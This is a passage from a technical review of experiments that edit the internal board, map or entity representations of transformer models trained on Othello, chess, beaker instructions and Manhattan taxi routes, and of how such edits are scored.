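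The unreachable boards are the best evidence against memorisation, but Li and colleagues also tested for it directly. They trained another model on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree. On games outside its training data, the model's top move was illegal only 0.02% of the time. However, different openings can lead to the same board, so some of the test boards may still have appeared in training.

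### Why the baseline is larger than the number of changed moves

Li and colleagues report that their edits change the set of legal moves by 2.12 squares on average. The null baselines, which are the unedited model's average errors when judged against B′, are 2.68 and 2.59. Both are clearly higher than the 2.12 or so errors one might expect from a model that is almost always right about the true board.

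The reason is that the top-N error always compares two lists of the same length. Suppose an edit adds *a* legal moves and removes *r*, so that *a* + *r* moves differ between the two boards. An unedited model that ranks the old legal moves perfectly then has an error somewhere in this range:

2 · min(a, r) ≤ null error ≤ 2 · max(a, r)

If the edit adds as many moves as it removes, both ends of the range are equal and the error is exactly *a* + *r*. If it adds one move and removes none, the model has to supply one more move than it predicts to be legal. The extra move is almost certainly wrong, which gives one false positive and one false negative, so the error is 2 even though only one move differs.

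The result is similar when an edit removes one of ten legal moves. The model gives all ten old moves about the same probability, so its top nine omit one of them more or less at random. Nine times out of ten, the removed move is still in the list and the error is 2, so a single changed move produces 1.8 errors on average.

So a changed move counts as one error when additions and removals balance, and as nearly two when the edit only adds or only removes moves. If the 2.12 squares include both additions and removals, the baseline should lie between about 2.1 and 4.2, which it does at 2.68. The edited error of 0.12 uses the same scale as the baseline, so comparing the two is still fair. However, subtracting 0.12 from 2.12 does not give the number of moves that the edit corrected.

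### One vector for each disc

In March 2023, Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* described a simpler representation of the board in the same network. The model predicts moves for both players, and the rules treat the two colours alike, so the next move depends on whether each disc belongs to the player about to move. Nanda found that the network records the board this way, with each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty".

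In the example after C5, it is white's turn and D5 is black, so the record has D5 as "yours". Flipping the disc to white means changing "yours" to "mine". One move later it is black's turn, and every disc that kept its color switches labels.

Linear probes for black and white did badly because the direction that means "white" when white is to move means "black" one move later, so the two meanings cancel out over a whole game. Such a probe can still recognise empty squares. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that identified all of them and guessed the colour of every disc would be about 76% accurate. Nanda and colleagues measured 75.0% for the best linear black-and-white probe. Their linear probe for "mine" and "yours", defined relative to the player to move, reached 99.6%, slightly better than the 98.7% of the best nonlinear probe.

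Nanda first edited the activations at a single layer, usually after layer 4, by reversing the sign of their component along the probe's direction for a disc. This worked fairly well in the few positions Nanda tried, but the newly legal moves tended to stay less likely than the originally legal ones. Legal moves in these games had log probabilities of about −2 and illegal moves about −11, and Nanda counts a rise from −11 to −4 as a major effect. With natural logarithms, that is a rise in probability from about 0.00002 to 0.02, compared with about 0.14 for an ordinary legal move. Such a prediction would have a top-N error of zero as long as the new moves outranked all the illegal ones.

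In the paper later that year, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's vector for the new contents ("mine", "yours" or "empty") at every layer, without gradient steps. They tested this on 1,000 cases and compared it with the gradient method. They also introduced an edit that erases a disc instead of flipping it.

| Edit | Null baseline | Error after the edit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip by gradient descent, natural set | 2.68 | 0.12 | 96% |
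| Flip by gradient descent, unnatural set | 2.59 | 0.06 | 98% |
| Flip by adding a vector | 2.72 | 0.10 | 96% |
| Erase by gradient descent | 2.73 | 0.11 | 96% |
| Erase by adding a vector | 2.73 | 0.02 | 99% |
| Add a vector, positions after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 | 94% |

The single-vector edit and gradient descent flip pieces about equally well. The single-vector edit is still an improvement, because gradient descent is powerful and could push the activations into a state the network never normally enters. Nanda was sceptical of the original gradient-descent method for this reason, but accepted that it had found something real. This concern applies less to a single vector whose meaning is known beforehand.

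The low error for erasures is perhaps the most surprising result in the table. Erasing a disc contradicts the input itself, whereas flipping one contradicts only what the model has to infer from the moves, since the input doesn't include colours. If C5 is in the list of moves, that square stays full for the rest of the game. This information is available very early in the network, where a linear probe can tell empty squares from full ones with 98.9% accuracy after the first attention step. Even so, adding the "empty" vector at each layer made the predicted moves match the edited board almost perfectly.

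As with the gradient method, editing too few layers often failed to change the predictions. Nanda and colleagues suggest that later layers may still use information that earlier layers wrote into the residual stream, or that the network may compensate for the edit, as some language models do.

### Do edits still work late in the game?

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* repeats the usual account that the network first updates its board and then uses the board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this order. At each layer, they read the board with a probe and provisional move predictions with the model's final classifier, then noted the first layer at which each was completely correct.

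From about move 30, the network sometimes computed the legal moves correctly before it computed the board correctly, and this became more common as the game went on. The pattern remained under looser criteria that required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that make the legal moves legal. One possible explanation is that the network uses a shortcut. Late in the game, few squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move, so combining "this square is empty" with something like "my discs surround it" may be enough to identify the legal moves.

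On 1,000 positions after move 30, Nanda and colleagues' edit to the board state reduced the error from 1.988 to 0.112, almost as large a reduction as in their main test. This suggests that the model still uses the board state late in the game, because the edit should have no effect if the model relied only on shortcuts that ignore the board.

Hazineh and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion the same year. They edited one layer at a time, turning the new board into activations with a linear map that approximately reverses their probe. Averaged over 50 games, the edit raised the similarity to the real alternative game most in the middle layers and early in the game. They suggest that late in the game the model might rely only on "surface statistics", meaning correlations among the moves that don't involve a board.

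Edits at the last two layers had no visible effect, even though the probe was 99.5% accurate there. This agrees with what Li and colleagues found when they started editing at too late a layer. Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller models. Edits worked about as well in a model with four layers and one attention head per layer as in the full-sized model, but had no effect in a one-layer model, although that model plays legal moves about 95% of the time. Hazineh and colleagues conclude that the one-layer model doesn't use its board record. That may be right, but only the final classifier runs after the model's single layer, so an edit to that layer's output would probably fail even if the model did use the record.

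The real disagreement is about late games, and some of it could come from the papers' use of different scores. Hazineh and colleagues plot how much similarity the edit adds, without dividing by how much it could have added. Late in the game, fewer legal moves seem to depend on any one disc, which is presumably why Nanda and colleagues' null baseline falls from 2.72 to 1.99. The scores for the two alternative boards may then be quite similar before any edit, which leaves less to gain. Nanda and colleagues account for this smaller starting gap by comparing their top-N error of 0.112 with a baseline of 1.988. However, they combine all positions after move 30, so their average could hide failures in the last few moves.

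The number of edited layers probably matters more. If the network settles some late-game moves in its early layers, an edit at one middle layer comes too late to affect them, while an edit at every layer can still change them. The same network could then produce both results. The 0.112 would also be weaker evidence than it seems that the network represents the full board late in the game. A shortcut that checks whose discs surround an empty square would respond to an all-layer edit too, because the edit changes the information it uses. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to apply both scores to the same edits, one layer and one move number at a time.

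### Replacing the whole board

The edits by Li, Nanda and their colleagues that have reported error scores all change one square and leave the rest of the activations roughly unchanged. The edited model's predictions might therefore depend partly on other information in the vector. Baldwin's 2024 paper *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* instead replaces the whole vector at the latest move with one built from a board.

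Baldwin trained a model of the same design on 5 million random games, with 99.8% legal moves, and fitted linear mine-and-yours probes to it. If W is the matrix of a probe's weights, its pseudo-inverse W⁺ turns a reading of the board back into activations as closely as possible:

x′ = W⁺ · (desired reading of the whole board)

The desired probe reading needs a number for each possible content of each square. Baldwin took typical values from real board positions, and calls this the least rigorous part of the method. The new vector x′ then replaces the residual stream after one layer. This discards anything in the old vector that the probe doesn't measure, and the later layers continue from the substituted board. Their attention steps still use earlier positions in the sequence, which come from the real game.

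Baldwin expected that replacing the model's board state with one from a different game would make the model incoherent. In one example with a ten-move input game, the probabilities after the edit weren't perfect, but they clearly separated the new board's legal moves from its illegal ones. Baldwin then ran about 28,000 such replacements, combining every partial sequence of one game with every partial sequence of another. The error was lowest when the replacement came after layer 4 or layer 5. The board mostly reverted to the real one if the replacement came earlier, and if it came later, the new vector lacked the intermediate results that the last layers need.

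The probe was most accurate at layer 6, so the best layer for reading the board differs from the best layer for changing it. This fits Hazineh and colleagues' finding that edits fail in the last layers, where probes are very accurate.

The 28,000 cases include edits at different layers and may all come from just two games. Pairing each of the 59 partial sequences in one game with each of the 59 in the other, and editing at each of eight layers, gives about 27,800 cases. The error is the probability that the model gives to illegal moves, so, as with legal-move probability mass, a model could do well while leaving out many legal moves. Despite these limits, the result suggests that a middle layer's board record contains most of what the model needs from the latest position to find legal moves.

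Baldwin also edited single discs by adding a vector at one layer. In an example with two flipped discs, the edits removed the illegal moves completely and gave the new legal moves the same probability as the other legal moves. The method also worked for putting a disc on an empty square, though an edit could also affect a neighbouring square.

### The model trained on human games

Nanda remarks that the version of Othello-GPT trained to play well, using human games, seems to have a much worse world model. The published evidence for this is probe accuracy. Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe misreads 9.4% of squares in that version, or about six per board, compared with about one per board in the version trained on random games. Li and colleagues report no error score for edits to the human-games version, and Nanda and colleagues used only the random-games version, so neither study shows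 that edits fail in the human-games version.

There is some evidence that edits to the board state affect the model's predictions. Li and colleagues used their edit to make what they call latent saliency maps. For a given predicted move, they flip the squares in the model's internal board state one at a time and record how much each flip lowers the move's probability. In the model trained on random games, the squares with large effects are almost exactly the ones that make the move legal.

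The agreement extends to some details of the rules. Suppose white can play C3 because black has C4 and C5 and white has C6. C3 no longer traps anything along this line if C4 turns white, but it still traps C4 if C5 turns white. So only the trapped disc next to the move should affect whether the move is legal, and in the maps only that disc does. A move that traps discs along two lines stays legal if one line is broken.

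In the model trained on human games, the squares that make a move legal usually matter too, but so do many others. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable for a model that has learned strategy, since good moves depend on the whole board. The model may instead have a poorer record of the board, and the maps alone aren't enough to decide between these explanations. The maps show that editing the record changes the predictions, but not whether the edited model would predict all the legal moves in B′.

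The poor probe results could come from strategy in the training games or from the small number of games. In another experiment, Baldwin generated 5 million games in which each player has a favourite corner and chooses the legal move closest to it 80% of the time. A model trained on these games has strong preferences among legal moves, yet linear probes still read its board accurately and edits to single discs still work. When Baldwin flips C2, for example, the model still prefers moves near the top left corner. This suggests that preferences alone don't make the model's record of the board less accurate, and that the small size of the human dataset is probably a cause of the poor results. The evidence is incomplete because a favourite corner is much simpler than human strategy.

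The probe may also be part of the cause. The 9.4% comes from a probe for black and white, and a probe for "mine" and "yours" might do better.

### Othello edits in 2025 and 2026

Nanda's first attempt to flip two discs at once had a weaker and more fragile effect than flipping one. In May 2026, *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* reported errors close to zero on 1,000 held-out cases, even for edits that change several squares. The paper uses two kinds of probe, and both give accurate edits. The first is an ordinary linear probe, which has 192 separate directions, three for each square. The second builds its directions from one vector for each square, one for each of the three possible contents, and a shared map that ties the combinations to the activations. To flip D5, the researchers take the difference between "D5 with my disc" and "D5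 with your disc" and translate it back into activations.

These errors aren't quite comparable with the earlier ones. For each test case, the researchers try ten strengths per edited square in every combination, which makes 100 combinations for two squares and 1,000 for three. They don't state whether they report the best result for each case. If they do, a near-zero error shows that some combination works, but strengths fixed in advance might do worse.

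They also count a move as predicted if its probability is above 1%, instead of taking the N most probable moves. This removes the inflated baseline, because an ideal unedited model makes exactly one error for each changed move. But a new legal move with a probability of 2% counts as a full success, even if the other legal moves have 14% each.

*MetaOthello*, from February 2026, tests whether an edit depends on a probe made for the right game. It trains models on two games at once. One variant, NoMidFlip, is ordinary Othello except that only the two outermost trapped discs turn over. In another, DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move to any square next to one of their own discs.

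For models trained on ordinary Othello and one of these variants, the researchers fit a separate set of probes to each game. Editing the board in one game with the other game's vectors works nearly as well as using the matching vectors. This holds even for ordinary Othello and DelFlank, whose probe directions are only moderately similar (an average cosine of about 0.67, against about 0.95 for NoMidFlip). The model therefore seems to have one board record that both games share. The paper used a single edit strength and didn't fully tune it, so the errors after editing may be higher than necessary.

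In the most recent work, from October 2026, Brodjian and colleagues trained four models of the same size, one on ordinary Othello and one on each of three simpler variants. In "adjacent-flip", a player may place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, diagonals included, and trapped discs still turn over. In "adjacent-noflip", the placement rule is the same but discs never turn over. The third variant keeps the ordinary placement rule but has no flips, so every game produces the fixed checkerboard.

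They steer the models in two ways. One follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe from a starting layer upwards, much like the 2022 method. The other uses the pseudo-inverse of a linear probe, as Baldwin did, but keeps the old vector and makes only the smallest change that gives the new reading:

x′ = x + α · W⁺ · (desired reading − current reading)

When α is 1, the probe's output matches the desired board exactly. Probes decode the board well in all four models, but each simplification of the rules made the board harder to edit. The main results come from one training run per variant, although results from shorter runs with three random seeds varied little.

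The adjacent-flip result is the most informative. Flips are rarer there, at 0.27 discs per move compared with 2.2 in ordinary Othello, but they still affect which moves are legal, so a model needs to track the board to predict perfectly. Even so, steering was much less effective than in ordinary Othello. This seems to conflict with *MetaOthello*, where edits worked in DelFlank, which has a similar placement rule. The difference may be that the *MetaOthello* models also had to learn ordinary Othello. A model that needs a board record for ordinary Othello can reuse it for DelFlank, while a model that learns only the simpler game has less reason to build one. *MetaOthello* also edits every layer, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

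Brodjian and colleagues explain their results by how strongly the prediction task pushes a model to compress the game into a board. In ordinary Othello, a disc can change colour many times and affect moves on the other side of the board, so a compact record of the current colours is very useful. In adjacent-noflip, a disc keeps the colour of the player who placed it, so a model could find the legal moves by looking up which squares the player to move has already used and allowing the empty squares next to them. This needs little more than an attention head that picks out one player's earlier moves. Hazineh and colleagues found that such heads make up more than half of the attention heads in each of the first six layers of ordinary Othello-GPT.

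## Edits to the board state in chess models

A chess square has 13 possible contents, compared with three in Othello, so a linear probe for the whole board has 64 × 13 = 832 directions instead of 192. Chess pieces never change colour, so the main studies delete pieces instead of flipping them as in Othello. The models in these studies learned from real games, not random ones.

Chess models also write each move as several tokens, which they predict one at a time. Karvonen's models read games such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" one character at a time. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) points out that the true board state is unclear partway through a move, for example at the "f" in "Nf3", which gives the column of the knight's new square but not the row. It therefore reads the board only at the full stops, which come just before White's moves. Davis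 and colleagues train separate probes for each stage of a move, such as the starting square and the ending square.

### Deleting the piece the model is about to move

Karvonen trained one model with 8 layers and one with 16. The best probes read 99.1% of squares correctly in the smaller model and 99.6% in the larger one, compared with about 75% in copies with random weights. The editing test has four steps:

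1. Run the model on a real game and find its most likely next move, such as a white pawn moving from c2 to c3.
2. Delete that pawn from the simulator's board to get the edited state B′.
3. Subtract the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream at several layers, leaving the text of the game unchanged.
4. Sample five moves and count how many are legal on B′.

Karvonen repeated this in 5,000 positions, which gives 25,000 sampled moves for each model.

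| Model | Legal on the original board | Legal on the edited board |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, unedited | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, unedited | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |

The edits more than double the share of the model's moves that are legal on the edited board. They also lower the share that are legal on the original board, as successful edits should, because a model that fully uses the edited board will sometimes choose moves that were illegal before the edit. For example, a white queen on d3 can move to c2 only after the edit removes White's pawn from that square.

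The two scores for the edited model put limits on how often this happens. Moves that are legal on both boards, or on neither, don't affect the difference between the scores, so

edited-board score − original-board score = share legal only on B′ − share legal only on B

For the larger model, the difference is 6.6 percentage points, so at least 6.6% of its moves, or about 1,650 of the 25,000, are legal only on the edited board. The share can't exceed 14.6%, because the other 85.4% of moves are legal on the original board. For the smaller model, the limits are 8.6% and 18.2%. Without the edit, at most 0.2% of either model's moves could be of this kind. So when a piece is deleted, the model stops moving it and also starts moving other pieces onto or through the square it left.

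This is the best evidence in the chess studies that an edit adds moves as well as removing them. However, it doesn't show what share of the newly legal moves the model finds, or distinguish moves onto the vacated square from moves that pass through it.

Karvonen doesn't break down the 8.0% of the larger model's moves that are illegal on the edited board. Some may be moves by the deleted piece, which would mean the edit was too weak. Others may be illegal on both boards, which would suggest the edit damaged something else.

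Karvonen used the probe to map White's pawns before and after deleting the c2 pawn. The pawn disappears from the map, but the edit also spills over to the other white pawns, which become less distinct. One possible reason is that the residual stream in these models has only 512 dimensions, so the probe's 832 directions can't all be at right angles to one another. Subtracting one direction must change the readings for some of the others. If the blurring affects the model's predictions as well as the probe's map, the model might try to move a piece onto a square that one of its own pawns still occupies.

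### Where and how hard to push

The main results come from edits at four layers of the smaller model and five of the larger one. Karvonen also tried editing a single layer of the smaller model:

| Edited layer | Moves legal on B′ | Difference from the unedited model, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0% | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6% | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4% | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5% | +44.5 |
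| 6 | 77.2% | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8% | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5% | +1.5 |

As in Othello, edits work best in the middle layers. A single edit at layer 5 comes within about five points of the four-layer edit. An edit at the last layer barely improves on the null baseline of 41.0%, presumably because the model has already computed its prediction by then.

At the first two layers, the edited model does much worse than the unedited one. A failed edit that left the model intact would score about 41%, so these edits must have disrupted its play. This may be partly because single-layer edits need a larger push. Karvonen's blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model* reports that the model repeats its old illegal moves if the push is too weak and produces random characters if it is too strong.

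Karvonen also tried many strengths in each position, looking for one that led to legal moves, and found one in about 98% of cases. That is an upper bound, because the search uses the simulator's answer to choose the strength. A fairer method chooses the strength from the activations themselves, so that the probe's score for the deleted piece falls to a fixed value. With x as the activations, w as the probe's direction for the piece, v as the edit vector and t as the target score, the strength is

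s = (x · w − t) / (v · w)

and the edit subtracts s · v. A target of −10 worked well, but the results were still 1 to 2 percentage points worse than with one fixed strength. So lowering the probe's reading by the same standard everywhere doesn't guarantee a better edit.

Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, measured how the best strength changes during a game. They deleted the model's preferred piece throughout the first 25 moves of 500 games, using strengths from 0 to 2. Strength here is the length of the edit vector relative to the rescaled residual stream. After the first move, a strength of about 0.3 gave a mean legal-move probability mass of 92% on the edited board, but the range that worked was narrow. They approximate its centre at move n by

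H(n) = 0.3 + 0.7e⁻ⁿ

This gives about 0.56 at the first move and 0.31 by the fourth. Davis and Sukthankar suggest that the vector carries finer information later in the game, and that a large edit can overwrite it. An edit of fixed strength may therefore fail at some points in a game even if the model uses its board record throughout.

### Probe vectors, random vectors and later positions

The largest chess test comes from Davis and colleagues in 2026. Their 12-layer model was trained on 94 million games that people and bots played online. For each test position, they subtract the probe's direction for the piece the model is about to move, at a strength of 0.5.

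The researchers sampled the outputs of 498,058 edits, including control edits with other vectors. After the probe edits, the mean legal mass on the edited board was 0.888, compared with about 0.41 for the unedited model. Results varied a lot between positions, with a standard deviation of 0.19, so some edits worked much less well than average. The edit strength may have lowered the mean, since it was well above the 0.3 that suited most moves in an earlier study by two of the same researchers. That study reached 92% on a different sample.

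The probe vectors left the model's top choice unchanged in only 0.05% of cases, compared with 98.75% for random vectors of equal length. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction, but this comparison doesn't show that the edit changes only the intended square.

Davis and colleagues' other control, which they call a patch, adds the model's own activations from six tokens later in the game. With the patch, the mean legal mass was 0.550 on the original board and 0.620 on the future board. They conclude that the patch disrupts the model.

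This comparison is less informative than the one with random vectors. The patch adds the later activations to the current ones instead of replacing them, so the network receives a mixture of two positions. Six tokens usually cover three moves by alternating players, so the patch also changes whose turn it is. Davis and colleagues don't report how the unedited model scores on the future board, so it's hard to tell how much of the 0.620 is due to the patch.

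A separate example edits four squares at once. After 1.e4 d5, the model gives 75.8% of its probability to moving the e4 pawn, which can capture on d5. The edit moves Black's d-pawn back to d7 and Black's e-pawn forward to e5, so the board matches the position after 1.e4 e5. White's e4 pawn can no longer capture or advance. After the edit, the model gives almost no probability to moving that pawn and 76% to moving the d2 pawn.

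That prediction is legal, but it doesn't look like normal play. After 1.e4 e5, people most often move the knight from g1 to f3. Legal mass doesn't measure this difference, because it counts every legal move equally. Researchers could run the model on the ordinary two-move transcript that leads to this board and compare its predictions with the edited model's.

### Edits built from sparse autoencoders

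A sparse autoencoder is a small network that reconstructs an activation vector from a few "features" chosen from a large set. Researchers hope each feature will represent one recognisable concept. If a feature represented only "white bishop on c1", editing it could remove the bishop with little effect on anything else.

Davis and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder for each layer of their chess model. Each autoencoder had 12,288 features for a 768-number vector and used about 14 of them at a time on average. The researchers made edit vectors from these features in two ways. In the first, they trained a linear probe on the features and translated its weights back into the residual stream. In the second, they averaged the features over positions where a piece was present and subtracted the average over positions where it was absent.

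Neither method worked well. In a further sample of 403,848 outputs, the mean legal mass on the edited board stayed at about 41%, close to the score with no edit. The improvements were statistically significant, but even a negligible improvement can be significant in a sample this large. A random vector would also score about 41%, since it hardly changes the output.

Probes on the autoencoder features also read the board less accurately, getting at most 88% of squares right, compared with 95% for probes on the residual stream. Davis and colleagues doubt that lost information is the main problem. They point out that the autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations without labels for pieces or squares, so it may combine unrelated parts of the position in one feature. In this model, the simpler probe on the residual stream gives much better control over the board, but all the edits use the same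 strength, so the autoencoder vectors might do better at another.

### Does an accurate probe find the board the model uses?

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models and found that, in most of them, the board state read by their probes had no causal role in the model's predictions. This finding seems to conflict with the results of the edits above.

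One study used an opponent's legal moves, rather than edits to activations, to test whether a chess model relies on the internal board state that a probe reads. The opponent chose moves that made the probe misread the board as badly as possible. If the model relied on the board state that the probe reads, it should then have made many errors. For a model trained on 16 million human games, each test game started with 20 random moves. The opponent that targeted the probe forced an error in 8.0% of games, compared with 24.4% for one that moved at random and 66.7% for one that looked directly for positions where the model was likely to play an illegal move.

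In every model, the direction in which changing the activations would improve the probe's reading was almost perpendicular to the direction that would improve the model's next prediction. This was true even of models trained to predict moves and report the board at the same time, some of which had almost perfectly accurate probes.

However, Balogh and Jelasity read the board only from the last layer. Karvonen's edit at the last layer also had almost no effect, although an edit at a middle layer of the same model worked well. A network may use its representation of the board in the middle layers to compute a move, while the board remains readable at the last layer even though the move no longer depends on it there. This would reconcile the two sets of results, and edits at the middle layers of Balogh and Jelasity's models would test it.

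### What deleting a piece leaves untested

In Davis and colleagues' test, the unedited model already puts about 41% of its probability on legal moves for B′, and nearly all the rest on moves of the deleted piece. Setting the probability of the deleted piece's moves to zero and rescaling the rest proportionally, without changing the activations, could raise the legal share to about 99%. This method would score higher than the actual edits, even though it doesn't use an internal board.

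The probe edits are still informative because they suppress the piece by changing a direction associated with that piece on that square. But a high legal mass mainly shows that the model stops choosing the piece. Neither chess study compares its edits with this simple filter, but Karvonen's results show that the edits do more than the filter would, since it wouldn't make the model choose moves that are legal only on B′.

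How much a deletion tests depends on which piece it removes. The three positions below come from ordinary openings, with White to move.

| Moves so far | Deleted piece | Legal moves in B | Legal moves in B′ | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.e4 e5 | White knight on g1 | 29 | 27 | 1 | 3 |
| 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 3.Nc3 Bb4 | White knight on c3 | 27 | 2 | 0 | 25 |
| 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 3.Nf3 Bb4+ | Black bishop on b4 | 5 | 32 | 27 | 0 |

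Deleting the g1 knight is typical of the published tests, since a model of human play would probably move that piece. The deletion removes the knight's three moves and adds only the rook's move from h1 to g1. A model that avoids the knight's moves can get a legal mass of 1.0 without ever predicting the rook move. Even a model that represents the edited board perfectly might give the rook move almost no probability, because people would rarely play it.

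The knight on c3 is pinned, which means it can't move without exposing its king to attack. If it is deleted, Black's bishop attacks the king, and White's only legal replies are to move the bishop or the queen to d2. Legal mass would work well as a score here because people rarely play either move in the original position, so the null baseline should be low, and avoiding the knight would not improve the score. But Karvonen's method would almost never choose this knight, because it only deletes a piece that the model is about to move.

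Legal mass can't show whether an edit worked if the moves that were legal before it all stay legal, as can happen when the edit deletes a piece that gives check. For example, when Black's bishop on b4 attacks the king, White has five legal moves, all of which block the attack. Without the bishop, those five remain legal and 27 others become legal too. An unedited model would already have a legal mass close to 1.0 on the edited board, so researchers would need to check whether the edited model predicts any of the 27 new moves.

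Researchers can use recaptures to test newly opened lines with moves that people would play. Suppose White has rooks on d1 and d2, d3 and d4 are empty, and Black has just captured a piece on d5. The model is about to recapture with the d2 rook. If researchers delete that rook, the one on d1 can make the same capture through the vacated square. This move was illegal before the edit and would often be the best move after it, so a low probability for it would be much stronger evidence of a failure than a missing rook move to g1.

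Researchers could also give the model a starting square and have it predict the ending square, as in the task from *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) gives the example of the bishop on f1. If the model predicts g1, it may not be tracking that the piece is a bishop, which can't move sideways. If it predicts g2, it may not be tracking that another piece is in the way.

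The same prompt could test an edit. The bishop in that position has five legal ending squares, and deleting White's g2 pawn would add g2 and h3. The model must treat the deleted pawn's square as empty to predict g2, and extend the bishop's line through that square to predict h3. A model that predicts g2 but not h3 would have updated only part of the line. The five original moves may still receive more probability than either new one, so it is most useful to compare the probabilities of g2 and h3 before and after the edit.

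Neither Karvonen nor Davis and colleagues report separate scores for opened lines, recaptures, checks or pins, and no other published study of chess edits appears to do so. Some of these scores could be calculated without new edits by sorting Karvonen's sampled moves by whether each was legal on the original board, the edited board, both or neither, and then by how the deletion affected it. Davis and colleagues' metric covers only one token at a time, so it can't show whether a piece moves along a newly opened line unless researchers also score the ending square.

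A test of checks and pins would also need its own ceiling, so researchers would first have to measure the unedited model's accuracy on real positions with similar checks, pins and blocked lines. A model that already makes errors on such positions can't be expected to avoid them after an edit. Balogh and Jelasity sorted the errors that their opponents provoked in unedited models. In every model, two of the most common types were moving a piece that can't move, perhaps because it is blocked or can't answer a check, and a mixed group that includes jumping over pieces and moving a king next to the other king.

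## Edits to entities, programs and maps

### Emptying two beakers

In 2021, before any of the Othello or chess edits, Belinda Li and colleagues edited how language models represented the contents of beakers, without using a probe. They used BART and T5, which had been pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text. Both have an encoder, which turns the input text into one vector per token, and a decoder, which writes new text from those vectors. The researchers trained both models further on Alchemy, a collection of instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids. Each text starts by listing what every beaker holds. For the editing test, they generated the texts automatically so that a program could check whether each new instruction was possible.

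The edit combines the encodings of two texts. Text A ends by draining the first beaker, and text B ends by draining the second. In text A's encoding, the vectors for the second beaker's description are replaced with those from text B. The description has the same words in both texts, but its vectors also reflect the final instruction. If the vectors record what each beaker holds now, the decoder should not write an instruction to drain, pour or mix either beaker.

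| Vectors given to the decoder | Instructions that fit both beakers being empty | Fit the first being empty | Fit the second being empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, text A | 20.4% | 96.2% | 21.6% |
| BART, text B | 16.1% | 24.1% | 87.7% |
| BART, mixed | 57.7% | 86.7% | 64.8% |
| T5, text A | 37.9% | 93.0% | 40.8% |
| T5, text B | 29.1% | 37.9% | 87.2% |
| T5, mixed | 75.4% | 86.8% | 84.5% |

The scores for a single beaker are easy to misread. Most of the mixture comes from text A, so a high score on the first beaker mainly shows that the replacement did little damage. A high score on the second shows that the copied vectors had an effect, but they could also have overridden the information from text A. BART given only text B scores 87.7% on the second beaker but 16.1% on both. The score on both beakers requires each instruction to fit both facts, which rules out a model that has switched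 from one text to the other.

The three scores also show which errors each model makes. For BART, 86.7 − 57.7 = 29.0% of instructions are consistent with the first beaker being empty but not with the second being empty, and only 7.1% are the reverse. So BART's most common error is to keep using the second beaker, which the edit should have emptied. T5's errors are more balanced, at 11.4% and 9.1%.

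If the ceiling is the score for text A on its own beaker, the edit closes about 49% of the gap for BART and 68% for T5. That ceiling is probably too high, because it covers only one empty beaker, while the edited state has two. An ordinary text that drains both beakers would give a fairer ceiling.

A bigger limitation of the test is that emptying a beaker only rules out instructions. Like legal-move probability mass in chess, the score doesn't reward completeness, so a decoder that always wrote "mix the third beaker" could get 100%. Filling an empty beaker would make new instructions possible, and researchers could then check whether the model ever writes them.

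Whether copying vectors works also depends on where a model stores information about the world state. In Alchemy, a probe can read a beaker's contents from the words that describe that beaker, but hardly at all from the words for other beakers. In the text-game engine TextWorld, by contrast, a probe on T5 gets all the facts about an object right 94.6% of the time when it reads mentions of that object, and 93.2% of the time when it reads mentions of a different one. Replacing the vectors for "chest" in a TextWorld text might therefore leave the chest's old state readable in several other places.

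### Moving a taxi to another intersection

In navigation, the simulator is a street map. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride lists an origin, a destination and the turns between them, such as N or SW. The most accurate model, trained on random walks, made legal turns 99% of the time, but the map implied by its routes was full of streets that don't exist.

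Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the same network, which they call TaxiGPT, and came to a different conclusion. They argue that its map is accurate and that it sometimes loses track of where it is on that map. To find its record of position, they average the residual stream over many moments when the taxi is at intersection v, and subtract the average over all intersections:

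u(v) = (mean activations at v) − (mean activations overall)

This gives one average vector for each of 4,516 intersections. At layer 18, the intersection whose vector is closest to the current activations is correct 99.7% of the time.

The residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, so the vectors for thousands of intersections have to overlap. Intersections that allow the same moves tend to have similar vectors. This affects how to score an edit, because moving the taxi between two such intersections doesn't change the legal moves.

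The paper's "teleportation" edit gets round this by using the destination. Suppose the destination D is one move north of intersection X and one move east of intersection T. The taxi's first move takes it to X, so the right next move is north. At that point the researchers subtract X's vector and add T's, once, at layer 11:

x′ = x + 1.5 · u(T) − 1.5 · u(X)

They leave the destination alone. If the model now treats the taxi as being at T, its top prediction should be east.

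In 200 test scenes, the edited model chose the move that leads from T to D 93.0% of the time. The unedited model never did, and edits with the vectors of random intersections succeeded 8.0% of the time. The researchers chose the edit strengths using the same 200 scenes, so 93.0% is the best of 25 results. The other 24 combinations of strengths gave between 49.0% and 91.0%. The researchers then ran the edit with the chosen strengths on all 24,877 eligible scenes, which cover 4,202 intersections as the target T.

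| How often the edit worked for a given T | Intersections | Share of 4,202 |
|---|---|---|
| In at least one scene | 4,172 | 99.3% |
| In more than half of its scenes | 3,951 | 94.0% |
| In every scene | 2,764 | 65.8% |

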